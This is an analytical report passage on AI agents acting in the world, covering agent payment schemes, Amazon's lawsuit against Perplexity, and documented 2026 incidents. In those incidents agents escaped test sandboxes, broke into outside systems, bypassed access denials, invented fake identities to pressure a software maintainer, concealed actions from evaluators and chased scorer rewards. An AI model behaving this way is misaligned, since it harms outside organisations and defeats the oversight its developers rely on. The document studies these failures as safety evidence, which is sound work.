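Some of this is already in commercial use. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, uses Agent Pay on several AI platforms. But Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, called it "early days" and said that the numbers were not yet significant. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that Visa had more than 175 card issuers testing agent payments in 45 markets by November, when it opened its programme to shops and their payment companies. One of the new participants, Worldline, had already completed live agent purchases in several European countries that summer.

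Miebach also described the current systems as a patchwork. Mastercard refuses to support the single-use virtual card numbers that some payment processors offer for agents, and regards them as an interim step toward full tokens. A bank that sees a virtual card number may not learn that an agent was involved, let alone what the agent's user had agreed to.

These schemes make it easier to trust an agent acting with its user's consent, and they might reduce the damage when it makes mistakes. They do little about an agent that does not use them. Most agents still seem to use ordinary checkout pages, where an agent with a saved card does not have to show the shop any evidence that its user consented. A signed mandate would become a real barrier only if shops recognised and refused agents' orders that lacked one.

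### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep some agents out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, and accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to protect Amazon's advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs to see", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

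On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted an injunction that barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). According to a report reproduced by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at a June hearing that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker noted that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

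The court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), they held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so the user, not the assistant, had accessed Amazon.

The decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a developer could still be liable if its agent has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from the developer's servers. The ruling also left contract claims open, and it was a judgement about Amazon's chances of success, not a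 final verdict.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court refused and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon objects on both security and commercial grounds. It says that Muse does not identify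 itself and appears to store customers' log-ins, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

The case was still running in December. A judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August ruling relied on the user's own computer doing the communicating, so the result may depend on whether the mobile version works the same way.

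The block on Muse is as relevant to step 3 as the case is. Amazon recognised an agent that, by its own account, did not identify itself, so large sellers can stop at least some agents. But refusing to deal with an agent does not mean the seller considers the order dangerous. Amazon would presumably sell the same goods to the same customer if they ordered them directly.

### Which checks weaken as agents improve

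CAPTCHAs, bot blocking and asking directly whether someone is an AI all depend on differences between people and programs that are shrinking. The same is partly true of identity checks by phone or video, because staff or software have to tell a real voice or face from a generated one. A seller could accept only registered agents, as Billtrust's site does in Visa's pilot, but it would still have to tell unregistered agents from people to keep them out without turning away ordinary shoppers.

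Other checks are no easier to pass for an agent that writes exactly like a human. A bank that compares a passport with official records, for example, is looking for a particular person. The same applies to a gun dealer's background check, a fingerprint scan on the cardholder's phone, a witnessed signature and a delivery that an adult must accept in person. More capable agents could still weaken these checks by breaking into accounts or persuading someone to approve a payment. Persuasion may be the greater worry for card authentication, since the bank confirms that the right person approved the payment but can't tell whether someone misled them.

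### Agents alone and agents with somebody's name

People disagree about whether these checks limit an agent acting alone. Those who think they do argue that bank accounts, leases and licences all lead back to a person or company that the law recognises. Experience so far is consistent with their view. GPT-4's testers had to supply the identity and money it used on TaskRabbit, and none of the assistants in Vals AI's refund test got past the bank.

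The other conclusion is that agents will borrow a person's identity. Nearly every shopping agent now on sale does this openly. Its user has already passed the bank's checks, and the agent uses the user's card, account and address. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives this some legal support, since the court treated the agent's visit as the user's own. An agent that needed more than its user's identity could look for other people willing to lend theirs, as the human allies in Karnofsky's account do.

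Whether an agent defeats the purpose of a check by using a person's identity depends on what that person knows. If a user asks an agent to buy something illegal, the checks still serve part of their purpose, because investigators can find a responsible person. If the user lent the identity for groceries and the agent orders something else, the order passes every check and the user learns of it afterwards. Spending limits and narrow mandates help most in this case. If the agent uses a stranger's identity without permission, that is ordinary identity fraud, which banks already spend heavily to detect.

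A borrowed identity is also useful only until its owner notices something wrong, and the owner receives card statements, letters from the bank and perhaps a call from a landlord. To use invented probabilities, if the owner has a 30% chance of noticing in any month, the agent's use of the identity goes unnoticed for a year only about 1.4% of the time. If an inattentive owner has a 5% chance of noticing each month, it goes unnoticed for a year 54% of the time and for a three-year lease about 16% of the time. These examples illustrate how much protection comes from people reading their statements. That protection is much weaker against an agent that has to wait only a few days for a parcel.

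The first conclusion is therefore right about an agent that starts with nothing, and is a serious objection to stories in which such an agent leases buildings and hires staff under its own name. The second conclusion applies to most agents in use. When an agent buys ordinary goods with a willing user's card, step 3 already holds without any deception, because the checks confirm that somebody will pay and nobody asks why the customer wants the goods. Step 3 is much less certain for goods that require a licence, documents that need a witness, and deliveries too large to leave on a doorstep.

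## What happened when agents acted on the internet without permission

Checks on customers don't stop an agent that directly accesses other people's computers. Agents from several companies did this in 2026, mostly during training and testing. The incidents are a useful test of the network boundary because the agents had different kinds of access. Some should have been offline, some had a connection their developers didn't know about, and some were online with permission.

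### Agents that should have been offline

The largest incident began in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in a sandbox separate from the public internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. They could get software through an internal service, and OpenAI intended them to work separately.

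Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The counts are approximate because the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

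The agents reached the public internet on 8 July, a day after OpenAI resumed the tests following a security repair. Over the next few days they ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and passwords. They also broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

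OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, the goal was a better test result. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the right flag, but they inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

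The boundary first failed on 26 May, when agents got online without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet use around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call did not recognise what it meant and advised that the test could continue.

In another case that June, an agent got online although its instructions ruled out web access. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that the agent kept developing its method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after it had finished the task. On 20 September, another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions, which led to the pause in training and tool use. OpenAI had upgraded its security in response to the July attack, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

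### A connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company whose test environments it was using, had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

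Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising in its reasoning that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the agent then used that company's passwords to get further into its systems.
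- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic finds the research model's behaviour encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says the standard safeguards on its public models, which were off during these tests, would have blocked the unauthorised actions.

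During one run, Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and all of them failed. A single run is only slight evidence about step 2 of the sufficiency argument, obtaining money, but it fits what happened in the shops and on RentAHuman, where agents found it much easier to reach a service than to pay for it.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many had a working connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be about one in 167. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so any others could also have gone unnoticed.

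### Agents that were allowed online

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI wanted to know what the models could do with the same resources as a capable human attacker, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, on 25–28 July 2026, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations.

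Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages may exaggerate how often an agent would do this by itself, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, who refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them to run harmful code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment built for opening suspicious files. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says that in several cases harm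 was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting people, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Some tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve legitimately, though agents sometimes acted without permission even when they had what they needed. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but an agent that already has full internet access has less to gain from escaping.

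OpenAI's agents also overstepped while doing ordinary research. On 18 June, one was looking up Australia's public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, denied it access to some information. The agent got in anyway and obtained non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also said that the models' visits to three other Australian sites appeared normal.

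The delay was arguably worse than the damage. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, which the government's own systems had not detected. The summary of Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) indicates that there were further delays within the government.

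In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases from June, including the agent that kept working on its route to the web. This brought the total on its disclosure page to 19, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. In two of the others, agents looking for public data went much further:

- One downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website that had initially blocked its request.
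- One entered an organisation's internal system, changed things there and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. It did not tell its evaluators what it had done.

In the remaining case, a GPT-5.6 Sol model spent test tokens from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, which its testers had not supplied. Programmers use these tokens to try out software, and OpenAI calls them worthless, as the Russian technology site iXBT noted. Forlini describes the result as an unauthorised purchase, but the agent paid a fee on a test network and could not have bought physical goods with the tokens. The agent's conduct is still worrying, because in its written reasoning it raised the question of permission and then dismissed it.

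Training may have encouraged some of this behavior. In the hospital-bed case, another AI model graded the agent's answers and marked some correct without consistently flagging how the agent had got them. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that cheating becomes more likely if the scoring program misses it and rewards the agent anyway. This is a plausible explanation for the agents' persistence, but it is still a hypothesis about which rewards mattered.

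Agents can also do unwanted things without breaking into a system. In September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which it had considered similar to misbehaviour it had already described.

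In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an AI agent had posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it. The incident did not involve the internet, and the agent affected data only through a colleague who believed its advice. By following it, the colleague accidentally exposed company and user data for about two hours to employees who had no right to see it.

### No recorded physical effect

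The table lists the incidents by date, with the access that the developer or user intended.

| Incident in 2026 | Intended access | What the agents reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal forum, March | Help for one engineer | Colleagues who read the forum, then company data | Social, then digital |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | None | Three organisations' systems, and 15 systems that ran malicious software | Digital |
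| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | Public information on the web | Non-public files | Digital |
| OpenAI: hospital-bed data, June | Public information on the web | 24 years of data the site had refused to provide | Digital |
| OpenAI: internal dashboard, June | Public information on the web | An organisation's internal system and 147,451 rows of data | Digital |
| OpenAI: test wallet, 26 June | A programming task, with no wallet supplied | A wallet of worthless test tokens | Digital |
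| OpenAI: isolated environment, June | None | The web | Digital |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Software from an internal service | Hugging Face, an application on another platform, and OpenAI's own research cluster | Digital |
| AISI's tests, July | The whole internet, for downloading tools | A software project and several strangers | Digital and social |
| OpenAI: training run, 20 September | None | The live internet | Digital |

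None of these incidents led to a recorded physical effect. AISI says that a few actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, but it describes none that affected anything beyond computers and the people using them. No agent is known to have ordered goods, hired a worker or sent anyone anywhere.

The lack of physical effects in the table reflects the agents' tasks at least as much as any limit on what they could do. Nearly all of the agents were pursuing digital goals, and an agent that needs a hidden string of text or a hospital statistic gains nothing from ordering a parcel. When Andon Labs gave an agent a goal that required physical work, it phoned painters.

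The incidents provide evidence about parts of a physical plan. AISI's agent invented identities and wrote to strangers without being told to, and messaging people is one way an agent could cause a physical effect. The agent only asked people to approve or run code, and they seem to have been suspicious. Collecting a package would take a stranger more effort, but the request might look less suspicious to someone who has never heard of such a scheme.

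The list of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI learned of three of its June cases only in August or September, and it said in September that it was still notifying organisations its models had affected in less significant ways, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, but it can include only cases that somebody noticed. AISI caught its agent because of unusual data transfers. An order from an ordinary shop would not have stood out in that way, although the person who received the parcel might have asked questions.

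### Chatbots whose users acted

Most physical harms attributed to language models in court come from conversations. In these cases the user allegedly acted on the model's output, so the model did not need to order anything, hire anyone or write to anyone else.

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Gemini drew Gavalas into a delusion that it was his sentient wife and gave him a series of missions. For one mission, he allegedly took knives to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that Gemini had told him would be carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and nobody was attacked. Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025, and the suit holds Gemini partly responsible. Google says Gemini repeatedly told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

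In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have also sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI.

All of these are allegations. A complaint includes only the messages one side selected, out of what may be thousands, and a person in a severe mental crisis might have come to harm without a chatbot. Causation is easier to argue in some cases than in others. Jaswant Singh Chail had already planned to kill the Queen when he told his chatbot about the plan, whereas the complaint against Google alleges that the idea of intercepting a truck came from Gemini.

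If that allegation is true, a program that could not send an email got a man to travel to a particular place with weapons, which is a more serious physical event than any in the table. Gemini allegedly persuaded its user that a truck was coming but could not send one, whereas an agent with internet access and money could have hired one.

The chatbots also reached far more people than the agents in the table, including some who were isolated or ill, while AISI's agents could approach only the people they found in four days. The lawsuits therefore suggest that a developer should expect some physical harm from a widely used chatbot even if it has no tools, but not that a conversation is more dangerous than an internet connection in any one case.

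### How the two views of the boundary fare

Nobody can calculate how often the network boundary held, because developers investigate and publish failures, not the runs in which nothing happened. Four of the ten incidents in the table involved environments that should have had no internet access. In the three at OpenAI, agents got past the restrictions, helped in September by a configuration error. In the fourth, Anthropic's tests, the boundary was missing from the start. In at least four of the other six incidents, the agents had permission to be online, so there was no block on internet access that could have failed.

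These incidents considerably strengthen the case for treating the network as the main boundary. Every intrusion into an outside organisation required a connection, so a working block would have prevented all of them. Limiting an agent's log-ins worked poorly on its own. OpenAI had not given its agents accounts at Hugging Face, but by 10 July one of them had found 14 working log-ins belonging to other people and shared them with the rest.

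However, the incidents weaken the claim that engineers can easily verify that a network is closed. Anthropic and Irregular believed for more than three months that their tests were offline. OpenAI repaired its boundary in early July, and agents got through it again within days. Even a boundary that engineers can check in principle fails if they check it too rarely or if the model they are testing is better than they are at finding gaps. AISI now plans to grant internet access only where staff can justify it, restrict that access more finely, and monitor runs as they happen.

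The evidence also gives some support to critics who call network access too crude a measure. In AISI's tests, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds with the same open connection as the other ten, so access alone does not explain the difference. The model mattered, and the badly specified tasks and the absence of instructions about contacting people may have mattered too. The agents in the Medicare, hospital and dashboard cases needed the web to do their work, so a rule against all access would also have prevented that work.

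The other safeguards that critics favour did no better. Agents got into websites that had refused their requests. They took actions even after their own reasoning included doubts about whether those actions were permitted. Automated graders missed misconduct, and monitoring often caught it weeks late. The safeguards that worked were mostly outside the developers' control, such as a sceptical maintainer and the software registry that removed Mythos 5's package.

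Some harms occurred entirely within the developer's own systems. The agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July, and on 6 October an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Disconnecting a model from the internet does not make its reports honest or protect the people who talk to it. Keeping every agent in the table offline would have prevented nearly all the intrusions, but the conversations described in the lawsuits could still have taken place.
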